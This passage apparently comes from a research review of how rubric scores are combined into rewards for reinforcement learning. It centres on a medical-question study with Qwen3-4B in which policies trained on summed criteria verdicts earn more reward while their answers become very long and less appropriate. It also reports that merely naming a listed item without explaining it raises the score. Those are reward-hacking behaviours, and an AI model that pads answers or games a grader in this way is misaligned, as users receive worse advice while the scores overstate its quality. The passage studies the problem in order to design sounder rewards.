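With Qwen3-4B, the gate raised the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct from 0.220 under the plain sum to 0.581. The policy trained with the gate also gave answers 44% shorter than those of a policy trained on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

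### Multiplying instead of adding

In two smaller experiments, multiplying scores worked better than adding them. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained models that answer questions about images, scoring the decision whether to reason at length, the reasoning and the final answer. Multiplying the three scores instead of averaging them raised the result on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, by 3.3 points. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) trained a smart-home assistant with a product of checks, so that failing any one of them reduced the reward to zero. Replacing the product with a sum lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%.

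Both comparisons used the product itself as the reward, whereas the log-sum rule uses its logarithm. If the factors were probabilities of independent events, training on the product would raise the average chance of joint success, but neither comparison checks whether the factors meet that condition. In *SAIL-RL*, scores rounded to 0 or 1 also worked better than graded ones, by 3.2 points on average. This is some evidence against methods that rely on graded probabilities, though it may only mean that this judge's intermediate scores were mostly noise.

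### The same medical criteria, added or grouped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a controlled comparison between adding up scores and requiring an answer to meet every criterion. The paper trains Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a language model checking each answer against 20 to 30 criteria. It keeps the criteria and training method fixed and varies how the verdicts are converted into a reward.

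They measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed, question-specific criteria that an answer meets, weighted by importance, and is close to what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used, such as whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. A different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both, and it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

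The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". The judge gives each group one yes-or-no verdict, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass. The table shows each method's average over three training runs.

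| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
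| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the sum of the verdicts raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The policy trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. ProRubric's policy wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Other changes recovered much less. Halving the length limit brought appropriateness to only 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria left it at 25.3. A second judge from another company gave lower scores throughout but also scored grouping higher than adding, at 22.4 versus 14.4.

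Adding the verdicts works badly here, but an AND is not the only alternative that works. Partial credit within each group did as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall mark, which lets the judge decide how much one failure should count. The researchers write that they "do not claim that hard conjunction is the better operator". They point out instead that in all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

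The experiment also doesn't test whether probabilities may be multiplied, because ProRubric asks the judge directly whether everything in a group holds. The verdict therefore already reflects any dependence between the criteria. The researchers assume independence only in an idealised formula that they use to explain the incentives. If a group's criteria are independent, raising the probability of one increases the group's expected score in proportion to the probability that all the others hold. In a group of five with each criterion at 0.5, improving one raises the expected score by only a sixteenth as much as it would if the other four were certain to hold.

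This also explains why requiring everything at once can be hard to learn from. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight sampled answers received identical rewards, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. This fraction is expected if each answer has about a 5% chance of passing. A sum of log-probabilities would still distinguish a near miss from a very bad answer if the judge could supply reliable probabilities, but the researchers didn't try one.

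Before any training, they also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. When the criteria were added up, mentioning an item from the list without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Grouping the criteria word for word removed that increase. But deleting the most important piece of advice lowered either reward by less than one point. For the grouped version, this is probably because many groups had already failed, so losing another criterion in them could not lower the reward further.

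All the trained versions in the table remain far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute ProRubric's remaining gap to its still adding points across groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single-group version has no other groups to add, yet it scored the same and wrote answers of nearly the same length. The long list of requirements is a more likely cause. An answer that must satisfy 20 to 30 requirements has to be long, whether the rule adds them or joins them with AND, and the physicians' criteria penalise important advice buried in a long answer.

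The main runs had no KL penalty, so the formula for the ideal policy doesn't apply to them. With a moderate penalty of 0.01, ProRubric's appropriateness rose to 48.0 and its coverage was 30.5, while adding gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. At 0.04, both policies stayed close to the untrained model, and the difference shrank to about four points.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score. This had a very different effect from training against the reward, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Picking the best of six leaves much less room to exploit a score than hundreds of training steps do, but the quality of the model that wrote those answers must have helped too.

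The benefit of grouping varied by subject. The next table uses a shorter set of four general criteria for appropriateness, so its figures differ slightly from those above. The middle column comes from one training run, and the other columns are averages over three runs.

| Subject | Adding, compared with no training | Grouping word for word, compared with adding | ProRubric, compared with adding |
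|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +11.0 | +13.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +7.6 | +6.8 |
| Science | −11.2 | +2.6 | +7.5 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.5 | +8.3 |

In science, the criteria require substantive work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so grouping had little unearned credit to remove. Of 300 edits that merely named an item, 195 left the reward unchanged. In writing, adding the verdicts improved appropriateness, for reasons the researchers leave open, and the extra gain from grouping word for word was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding even beat ProRubric on ResearchQA, 62.9 to 61.1. The research questions in that test need broad answers, so each additional point has some value even if the answer misses others.
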